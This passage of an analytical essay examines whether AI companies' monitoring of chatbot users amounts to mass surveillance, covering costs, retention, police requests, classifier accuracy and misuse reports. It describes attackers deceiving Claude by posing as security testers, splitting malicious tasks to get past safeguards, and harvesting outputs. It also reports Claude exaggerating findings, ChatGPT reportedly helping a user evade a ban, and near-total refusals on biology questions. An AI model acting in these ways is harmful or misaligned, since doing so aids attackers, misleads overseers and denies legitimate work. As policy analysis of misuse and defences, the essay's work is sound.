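Marlinspike's argument about efficiency is stronger. If people send a chatbot one billion messages a day and a human needs 10 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 10 billion seconds. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so the company would need about 347,000 people. At an assumed $15 an hour, their wages would be almost $42 million a day.

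A language model doing the same job would process the messages as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the average message has 500 tokens, the model has to read 500 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $50,000 a day.

The comparison overestimates how fast people read. Five hundred tokens is roughly 375 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace, so reading everything properly would take more than three million people.

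Published prices fall on both sides of the assumed one. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5 nano in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens, which would halve the bill to $25,000. Anthropic launched the more capable Claude Haiku 4.5 that October at $1, which would raise it to $500,000. Writing out a score adds a little to the bill, and rereading earlier messages for context adds more. A system that reread twenty earlier messages with each new one would multiply the reading bill by 21, to about $525,000 at the GPT-5 nano price. A company running its own models presumably pays less than these list prices, and it can use a much smaller classifier for the first pass.

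Earlier agencies could not read messages this cheaply. Under Project Shamrock, which Underwood and Saiedian describe, American telegraph companies handed over international telegrams until the mid-1970s. At its height, intelligence staff analysed 150,000 messages a month. At the 2025 rate, ChatGPT users send that many in about five seconds. By 2006 the NSA could transcribe and index a million recordings a day, so one linguist could search them for keywords. But a keyword search finds only the words someone thought to look for. The journalist Garrison Lovely, McKenzie's guest on Complex Systems, gives an example of a language model finding what such a search could miss. GPT-4, by now an old model, went through the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron and found employees discussing fraud through a Cookie Monster analogy.

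The arithmetic supports the word "efficient" only in the sense of reading more for less money, which does not necessarily make the reading useful. The Open University quotes a US oversight board that reviewed the NSA's bulk phone records programme in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

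### Governments using AI to watch the public

The same arithmetic applies when a government reads data from other sources, and this was one issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance but would not let a supplier decide which lawful uses to allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March.

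The two sides were arguing partly about what "lawful" still allows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This market is already large. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler describes surveillance contractors doing things the government would need a warrant to do itself.

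Anthropic did not contradict itself by opposing government mass surveillance while monitoring its own users. A company that checks how people use its product sees only what they do with that product, and its main sanction is to close their accounts. A government that combines location data, bank records and camera footage can watch people who have never used a chatbot, and it can imprison them. Marlinspike's remark was about the companies, so evidence of how governments use AI does not show that he was right.

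There is still a connection, because a government can do more with stored data when reading it is cheap. McKenzie thinks Americans tolerated FinCEN's database partly because the government could bring only about a hundred complex prosecutions a year, and would bring them against drug traffickers and terrorists. If a suspicious activity report is 1,000 tokens long, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read a year's reports for $400. A government that obtained an AI company's stored conversations could search them just as cheaply, whatever the company's reason for keeping them.

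## Why companies keep readable conversations

Even if OpenAI stopped looking for misuse, it would still hold most of its users' conversations in a form its staff could read. It keeps them to show people their old chats, to remember facts about users, and to train later models. This counts against Marlinspike's third premise, that the effort to prevent misuse drives the surveillance. The premise fits business customers better, because AI companies often keep their text only to look for abuse.

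Even if a company would store a chat for reasons other than safety monitoring, safety checks may make it keep the text for longer or show it to more people.

### Features, training and advertising

Users expect to be able to reopen old conversations, which gives companies a reason to store them that has nothing to do with safety. In principle, a company could encrypt this history with a key stored only on the user's devices. Memory, which uses past conversations in new answers, is harder to provide that way because the server has to process the old text. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past chats since April 2025.

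Training gives companies a reason to keep text for much longer. OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. Anthropic began asking consumers for permission in August 2025. It may keep the chats of those who agree for up to five years in a de-identified form, compared with two years for the text of a flagged chat. Anthropic's users can refuse the training but not the safety checks.

Advertising is a newer reason to keep conversations. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads in most countries, and OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT two months later. Choosing ads from what someone said over the past year requires a stored record, though showing an ad for tents right after a question about tents does not. Advertising can't be the whole commercial explanation, because Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of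 Claude and still stores chats.

### Project Lily

People also read chats for commercial reasons. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts. The article is based partly on leaked documents. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, which can be a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several of ChatGPT's replies.

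The dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used the chatbot for and may include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first uses software to remove personal information from the chats, and it admits that this software makes mistakes. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

Project Lily is separate from OpenAI's safety review and aims to improve ChatGPT's answers, so it would presumably continue if OpenAI stopped policing misuse. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Marlinspike's claim that many more people see a chat than the user realises is therefore more accurate than his explanation of why they see it.

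The two kinds of review overlap. One guide tells contractors to escalate any task that raises a potential safety concern, so OpenAI's safety staff may see a chat that was picked to improve the product. The contractors also train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree with people. Marlinspike would presumably be glad to see OpenAI fixing this fault in the model instead of policing its users. But OpenAI fixes it partly by paying people to read users' conversations, so a company that focused on fixing its models would not necessarily read fewer chats.

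### Where safety is the reason

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and API customers can keep their own history. Without safety monitoring, OpenAI would have much less reason to keep its 30-day logs of their traffic.

Anthropic's decision to end zero retention for its most capable models is probably the best evidence for Marlinspike's premise. The company seems to want the stored text for catching misuse rather than for training. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, influence campaigns and cyberattacks, and says the company shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

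Some of this monitoring also protects Anthropic's business. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. Anthropic presented this as a security threat, but any company would want to stop rivals from copying its product.

Ordinary security is a weaker reason to keep readable text. If a thief steals a customer's password, the company needs to work out when and from where the thief logged in. It can do most of that without the conversations.

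### The New York Times order

For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats because of a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times had sued it for training models on the newspaper's articles, and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing them. The publishers' lawyers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete.

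The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary and deleted chats, and ordinary API traffic. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. One user tried to intervene in the case and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang rejected that description because a private company was only setting data aside for a lawsuit. She was right by Clarke's definition, since nobody was searching the chats for suspects.

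On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI could go back to its usual deletion schedule, but it kept the data it had already set aside and still had to preserve data from some accounts the publishers had identified.

The publishers got more from OpenAI's ordinary storage. They asked for a sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. Wang told OpenAI to hand them over with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had them because it keeps consumers' chats by default, so ending its safety monitoring would not have kept them from the publishers' lawyers.

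### What the police ask for

Governments are asking for chatbot records much more often than they did two years ago, according to OpenAI's published counts.

| Requests to OpenAI | Conversations or files | Other account data | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold between the first and last of these periods, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled. The numbers are still small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, and it disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies.

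Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for other data and provided some in seven cases. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main counts exclude American national security demands, which the law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025, so the true number could be zero or more than three times the number of its ordinary content requests.

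OpenAI says it gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2026) says it also responds to valid civil requests from private litigants and, where the law allows, notifies users before disclosing anything.

Legal demands for user data result mostly from storage, and they would continue if companies stopped checking for misuse. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. A suspect had told an undercover agent investigating a child abuse site about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one in which Sherlock Holmes met a Star Trek character. Investigators wanted OpenAI to identify the person who had typed them. The prompts were harmless and contained nothing for a misuse classifier to flag, but they were useful to the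 police because OpenAI had a record connecting them to an account.

Safety monitoring adds to what the police can obtain. With a warrant, they could obtain a flagged chat long after the user deleted it. Under American law, the police can also ask a company to preserve an account's data, usually for 90 days, while they apply for a warrant. Anthropic received seven such requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. A company can only preserve data it still has. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal's developers in 2016, they could provide only the times when a user's account was created and last connected.

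### Did Anthropic build a system to track activists?

In September 2026 several outlets reported that Anthropic was building a system to track opponents of AI. The original report, by Daniel Boguslaw in The American Prospect, relies on a job advert and a podcast interview from 2025, along with earlier newspaper reports about threats to the company. The advert was for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats, and it listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime. It also mentioned gathering open-source intelligence, or information from publicly available sources.

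On the podcast, an Anthropic security manager described a protest in a city that one of the company's executives was visiting. The organisers moved the protest earlier, and Samdesk, a firm that Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning. Anthropic took the executive into the hotel through a service entrance. Another member of the security team said he wanted the team's work to become more "predictive and preventative".

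This is good evidence that Anthropic watches for protests near its staff. Activists also have reason to dislike being listed with terrorists. But Boguslaw gives no example of Anthropic searching Claude conversations to find or follow activists. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) uses the label "pre-crime" in its headline, but neither outlet quotes Anthropic using the term.

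Anthropic did not answer the Prospect's request for comment. Ulaş (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, a Turkish article based on the Prospect's report, says the company rejects the allegations. Anthropic's own closest statement to an explanation came earlier, in July, when it told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal found that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police.

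One of the cases did begin with a Claude conversation. In 2025 Anthropic told the San Francisco police that a user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Dario Amodei "in his sights". The police neither arrested nor charged him, and he later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its policy. Boguslaw treats the refusal as making matters worse, and it did leave officers to judge the threat from the company's description. But it also kept the police from reading a private conversation without a warrant, which many privacy advocates would normally support.

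Anthropic also reports threats against others. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman after Anthropic reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. These two reports came from monitoring what people typed to Claude, and probably would not have happened without it. Anthropic bought the protest alerts from Samdesk, and could keep buying them even if it stopped looking at chats.

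### Laws that require companies to look

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for Anthropic over the San Francisco case. According to Common Dreams, he said AI companies face significant liability if they fail to report a possible crime and it then happens. He also thinks that as the companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people, including some who shouldn't be targets. A company facing such liability might monitor its users mainly to protect itself in court.

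Some legislators have gone further and required companies to detect danger. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs, with exceptions such as customer service bots. Operators must have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of these referrals to the state each year, without including personal information. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

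New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help.

An operator can't refer the right people to a crisis line without checking what everyone types, so these laws create a duty to monitor. But the duty is fairly narrow. Software can recognise a suicidal message, show a helpline number and update a count without saving the message. California doesn't require the operator to attach a score to the user's account or have an employee read the chat. The required check is therefore more like a spam filter than OpenAI's referral system. A company that expects lawsuits may well keep more than the law requires, to prove that its protocol worked.

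American law on child sexual abuse material lengthens retention. A provider that reports such material must preserve the contents of the report for a year, up from 90 days before Congress changed the law in 2024. OpenAI says its reports may include the material itself and information about the user responsible. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it also checks uploads for this material.

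### Whittaker's explanation

Meredith Whittaker, who now runs Signal, explains AI surveillance differently from Marlinspike, its founder. At a technology conference in 2023, she called AI a surveillance technology and argued that it grew out of the business model that online advertising established in the late 1990s. A few companies had gathered enormous amounts of data and computing power to sell ads, which enabled them to build modern AI. Their AI products give them reasons to collect more data.

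Meredith Whittaker has since extended the argument to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Constantin (2026), in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*, reports her view that agents with access to people's messages, calendars and credit cards amount to pervasive surveillance infrastructure. An agent that books a restaurant for a group of friends may need to read their messages to find out when they are free, even if no one is checking for misuse.

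Whittaker's account fits consumer chatbots better than Marlinspike's does. It explains why companies want long histories and training data, and why OpenAI pays contractors to read harmless chats. It is less able to explain Anthropic's retention rule for business customers, who were already paying and whose objections gave the company a commercial reason to back down. A defender of Whittaker could reply that a disaster involving Claude would be worse for business than objections from some banks. That may be true, but by the same reasoning the business model could explain almost anything a company does.

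The disagreement matters because the two accounts predict different results if companies stop policing misuse. For an ordinary ChatGPT user, Whittaker's prediction looks more accurate, because OpenAI would still have the conversations and anyone with a court order could still get them. But OpenAI would no longer search them for suspects. That search makes the monitoring mass surveillance under Clarke's definition, and OpenAI does it mainly for safety.

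## What monitoring users catches and what it misses

The best argument for monitoring users is that an AI company can sometimes detect an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a missile's guidance software is describing the missile to a company that can end his access. Governments and UN investigators usually learn about such projects later, from recovered hardware. Monitoring also doesn't have to catch everyone to be worthwhile. If AI could help someone start a pandemic, one detection might justify a considerable loss of privacy.

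The strength of the argument depends on how often monitoring works. The public record on that is one-sided because companies publish cases they caught and can't count the ones they missed.

### What the companies have caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained.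 Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

Anthropic confirmed that a handful of break-ins succeeded before it interrupted this campaign. Outsiders also have to take the company's word for most of the story, because it named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the hackers' servers, that other security firms could use to check who was responsible. It did admit that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details that didn't work.

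More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator who had used Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. To reach hotel guests, the operator compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had published its own report on that method in July. Its report is good evidence that the hotel Wi-Fi attacks were real, but it doesn't establish how much Claude contributed.

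The same collection includes the case of a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, since the group asked Claude about the failure within hours. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

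OpenAI publishes similar reports on what it finds by monitoring its users. In February 2025 it said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a surveillance tool meant to watch Western social media for protests against the Chinese government.

Banned users often return. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days. Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm.

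Defenders of monitoring can still use this case. The classifier had already blocked the dangerous requests, but a company that only blocked requests would never have learned about the platform.

### Misuse that no single message reveals

The Chinese espionage group broke its attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself. An Iranian group that built spying tools worked through 16 separate free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten of the Iranian group's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller pieces.

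A dating scam was even harder to detect from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, so someone who read any one exchange perfectly might still have found nothing wrong. The studio committed the fraud elsewhere, by advertising the service to customers as fully human.

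In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for what distinguishes the most dangerous hackers among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude had helped and how much damage could result. The number of hacking techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). The Chinese espionage group scored 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

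That is a reason to look at sequences of behaviour. But the study covered only accounts of people Anthropic had already banned, so it can't show how well these patterns separate hackers from the many security professionals who do similar work legally.

Anthropic can detect some misuse without reading messages. Most of the dating studio's accounts came through networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic often finds such accounts from how people create and use them. To detect hacking and weapons work, however, the company probably needs to read messages and keep them for a while. The case for monitoring is therefore stronger for keeping linked records, which makes it mass surveillance under Clarke's definition, than for simple blocking, which few people object to.

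### How accurate the classifiers are

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the best published figures for a recent misuse classifier. Anthropic built the classifier to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks every exchange with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate AI model helps check it again.

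When the team ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced its predecessor, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An intermediate design cost about 50% more than the predecessor, and the new system costs less than a fortieth as much as that design. The new system would therefore add around 1% to the cost of running the model, so expense is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked.

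The 0.05% includes correct and mistaken flags. Very few people seriously ask a chatbot for help with nerve agents, so most flags are presumably false positives, meaning harmless conversations that a classifier flags as harmful.

Nobody can calculate what share of dangerous requests the classifier catches in real traffic, because nobody knows how many get through unnoticed. Researchers instead use red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. In over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no one found a single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. However, some experts working outside the official contest did beat an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

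Weapons of mass destruction are also a fairly narrow subject, and classifiers for broader subjects get in the way of far more legitimate work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports on outside firms' tests of Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis found that the model handed about 8% of tasks to a weaker one, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Biologists can therefore face a very high refusal rate even when the average across all users is low.

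Anthropic says it is trying to reduce false positives, partly by looking at signs of whether an account is trustworthy. This would probably work, but as with vetted access, the company would have to know more about the user.

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed some launches, so the company is evidently willing to lose money over this. His explanation doesn't make clear whether the classifiers miss too much, flag too much, or both.

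### A billion messages and a thousand dangerous ones

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose people send a chatbot one billion messages a day, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. If a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 950 dangerous messages and about one million harmless ones.

Suppose the company runs a second check on everything the classifier flagged. This check also catches 95% of the dangerous messages that reach it, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

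| | Dangerous messages | Harmless messages | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,050 |
| Still flagged after the second check | About 900 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

The second check makes human review feasible, though still expensive. If each message takes five minutes to review, the company would need more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days to read everything the classifier flagged, but only about 114 to read what remains after the second check. Of the messages they open, 11 out of every 12 are harmless, which adds up to more than 3.6 million harmless messages a year. The two checks together also miss about 100 dangerous messages a day.

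These results depend on the assumptions, and nobody knows how many messages are really dangerous. If only 100 of the billion were, the reviewers would find one for about every 110 harmless messages. The example also optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both checks might wrongly flag a crime novelist's murder scene, especially if both are language models with similar training. If the second check wrongly passed on 20% of the harmless messages instead of 1%, reviewers would face 200,000 false alarms a day.

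In one respect the example is too pessimistic about monitoring. A person planning an attack may send dozens of dangerous messages, which gives the company more than one chance to notice. (The novelist sends dozens too.)

The acceptable error rate depends on what the company does with a flag. If the classifier only blocks answers, someone who sends three messages a day would be wrongly refused about once a year, which is annoying but tolerable. The same error rate would be much harder to defend if each flag meant that a stranger read the conversation, and no sensible company would send the police a list of flagged users if 11 out of 12 had done nothing.

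### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before killing herself, DW reports. Police said the attack also injured about 25 people.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems for detecting misuse had flagged her account in June 2025. She had described gun violence to the chatbot over several days. Fortune (2026), drawing on The Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some urged the company to do so, according to Israel National News, but its leaders decided against it.

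OpenAI said the case fell short of its referral rule because it had not identified credible or imminent planning (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). It closed the account but contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

The ban may not have achieved much. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim by Mother Jones that ChatGPT helped the shooter avoid another ban. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes another media report, from November, that the chatbot joined in her violent fantasies in the months before the attack. These accounts need some caution. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the Mother Jones article does not describe its sources.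 If these accounts are right, OpenAI either missed the later conversations or failed to act on them, and its model also failed by answering.

OpenAI has since loosened that rule, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OpenAI also faces several lawsuits. In September, seven months after the attack, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, as The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports.

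Supporters of monitoring can argue that the software worked and that people then made the wrong decision. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act. However, they already knew her. Israel National News reports that officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI's information might have persuaded them to keep the guns away for longer, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

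Marlinspike's supporters can reply that OpenAI's staff examined a teenager's private conversations and eight people still died. They can also object to judging the decision by its outcome. The employees in June 2025 didn't know which of the people describing gun violence to ChatGPT would shoot anyone, and almost none would. OpenAI has not said how many similar accounts it was closing at the time. Reporting them all to the police looks like an easy choice in hindsight if there were 20, but if there were 20,000, it would have meant many police visits to people who write horror stories or have disturbing thoughts they will never act on.

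That missing number matters more to the policy question than anything in the leaked chats. Tumbler Ridge is good evidence that monitoring can find a dangerous person, but without that number we can learn little from it about how many harmless people a company would have to report to stop one dangerous one.

### Would dangerous people just switch models?

If Marlinspike's argument about encryption carries over to AI, serious criminals will avoid monitoring by switching to open-weight models. Some people in the threat reports had already started to do this. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences was also running a model on an internal network. The platform for life scientists began sending biology questions to more permissive models after Anthropic's ban. The Chinese social media tool that OpenAI uncovered appeared to run partly on Meta's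 open-weight model, Llama.

But many of these people went to a lot of trouble to keep using Claude, disguising their locations and opening new accounts after each ban. A Russian espionage operation used a monitored American model even though it could surely have set up an open-weight one. The serious criminals Marlinspike describes don't always make the extra clicks to avoid monitoring, at least when the monitored product is better. However, Anthropic can't see anyone who switched completely to unmonitored models, so its reports can't show how common switching is.

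Defenders of monitoring reply that the strongest models are closed, so a person who switches has to use a weaker one. Anthropic gives an example in which this seems to have mattered. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu worked with Claude for weeks, but classifiers on the better models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. An open-weight model might well have helped as much, but the researcher did not get help from a much stronger model.

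Open models are only months behind closed ones, however, and rivals are using the closed models to narrow the gap. Anthropic says it observed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in which operators affiliated with Alibaba harvested Claude's answers to help train the Chinese company's Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. Monitoring the best models therefore delays misuse more than it permanently prevents it. A delay of a few months could be enough for software companies to fix the flaws that a new model can find, but it's less useful against a new virus, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer.

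The reply is already weak for everyday crime. Apart from one case of harvesting answers, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable and Mythos. This may mean that the safeguards on the strongest models work. It also means that criminals and spies can do a lot with weaker models. A scammer, for example, can use one to write 4,700 plausible dating profiles. Open-weight models will match these weaker models first.

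Someone in a crisis is less likely than a professional criminal to switch to an open-weight model. A person who tells ChatGPT about wanting to hurt someone usually hasn't compared the privacy of different models, and few would set up their own server first. Monitoring an ordinary chatbot could therefore still catch such people even if open-weight models became just as capable. But the company has to guess from a conversation whether the person means it, and OpenAI guessed wrong in the Tumbler Ridge case even though a dozen employees discussed the account.

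## Whether accurate monitoring can still do harm

Marlinspike would probably object to an AI company's monitoring even if its software flagged everyone who used the chatbot to break the law and nobody else, so that the police heard only about guilty people. He explained why in June 2013, days after the first leaks about the NSA's internet surveillance.

### The lobster argument

Marlinspike (2013) argues in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* that people can't know they have done nothing wrong, which is the reason some give for not minding surveillance. American federal criminal law fills roughly 27,000 pages, and he quotes the law professor James Duane, who had seen reports that even the Congressional Research Service cannot count the crimes in it. One such crime, according to Marlinspike, is possessing a lobster below a certain size, even if you bought it in a shop. A government with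 all of someone's emails and phone calls could almost certainly find some offence. Few prosecutors would pursue a case over a lobster, but if everybody is guilty of something, the people in power can punish whomever they like.

The rest of his argument is about laws that people later decide were wrong. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal. Colorado and Washington had legalised marijuana shortly before. Marlinspike doubts that either change would have happened if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, because voters would never have met a same-sex couple or anyone who had tried marijuana. He thinks free speech can't replace that contact, because people's desires depend on what they have experienced, and hearing about another way of life changes those desires less than seeing it.

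The claim that there are too many laws to count is the easiest to accept. It matters less for chatbots at the moment, because OpenAI volunteers information to the authorities about violence and child abuse material, not every offence its users mention.

The claim that reform depends on lawbreaking is true of only some reforms. Women won the vote mostly by arguing for it and pointing to places where women already voted. Voters can also learn from abroad. An American curious about tolerating marijuana could have visited Amsterdam, where cafés have sold it openly for decades. But the Dutch cafés partly support Marlinspike's argument, because they rely on the authorities choosing not to enforce the law against them.

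Perfect enforcement might even speed up reform. President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that the most effective way to get a bad law repealed is to enforce it strictly. He was probably right about laws that most voters break. If drivers got a fine every time they sped, many speed limits would soon rise. But strict enforcement of the sodomy laws in the 1950s would have jailed a great many gay men, and most voters would probably have put up with it. Marlinspike's argument works best for laws against things that only a minority wants to do.

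The same objection applies to blocking answers. A chatbot that refuses to help with an illegal act makes the act harder without involving the police. If people came to depend on chatbots for most things, and the chatbots refused to help anyone break any law, the result would be closer to the world Marlinspike feared than one where a company keeps records and rarely acts on them.

### Imperfect on purpose

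Marlinspike still seems to hold much the same view, since he wants law enforcement to stay "deliberately imperfect". The Conversations with Tyler interview summary doesn't give his reasons, so the 2013 essay is the best source for them.

Police once had to assign an officer to follow a suspect, so they could never follow everyone. That limit protected liberty, though nobody designed it to. Phones removed it, and a society that wants the limit back has to create it deliberately, for example by requiring warrants or making companies delete records.

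The summary doesn't define the consent-based surveillance that he tentatively prefers to the centralised kind. Presumably, neighbours who choose to share doorbell footage after a burglary would be an example of it, while a city that runs every camera itself would be an example of centralised surveillance. Consent-based surveillance keeps enforcement imperfect because some people refuse, but a person planning an attack is among the least likely to agree. Refusing could also look suspicious. If only one chatbot user in a hundred turned monitoring off, the police might take an interest in that user.

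### What people stop reading

Monitoring can also lead people who don't intend to break the law to avoid subjects that are legal but look bad, because they know somebody may be watching. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because users can't see how accurate the software is.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this effect on Wikipedia after the NSA leaks of June 2013. He chose 48 English-language articles matching terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million in all. He then fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the leaks to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual change.

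| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same, without "Hamas" | Just under 25% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | About 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without outliers | About 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

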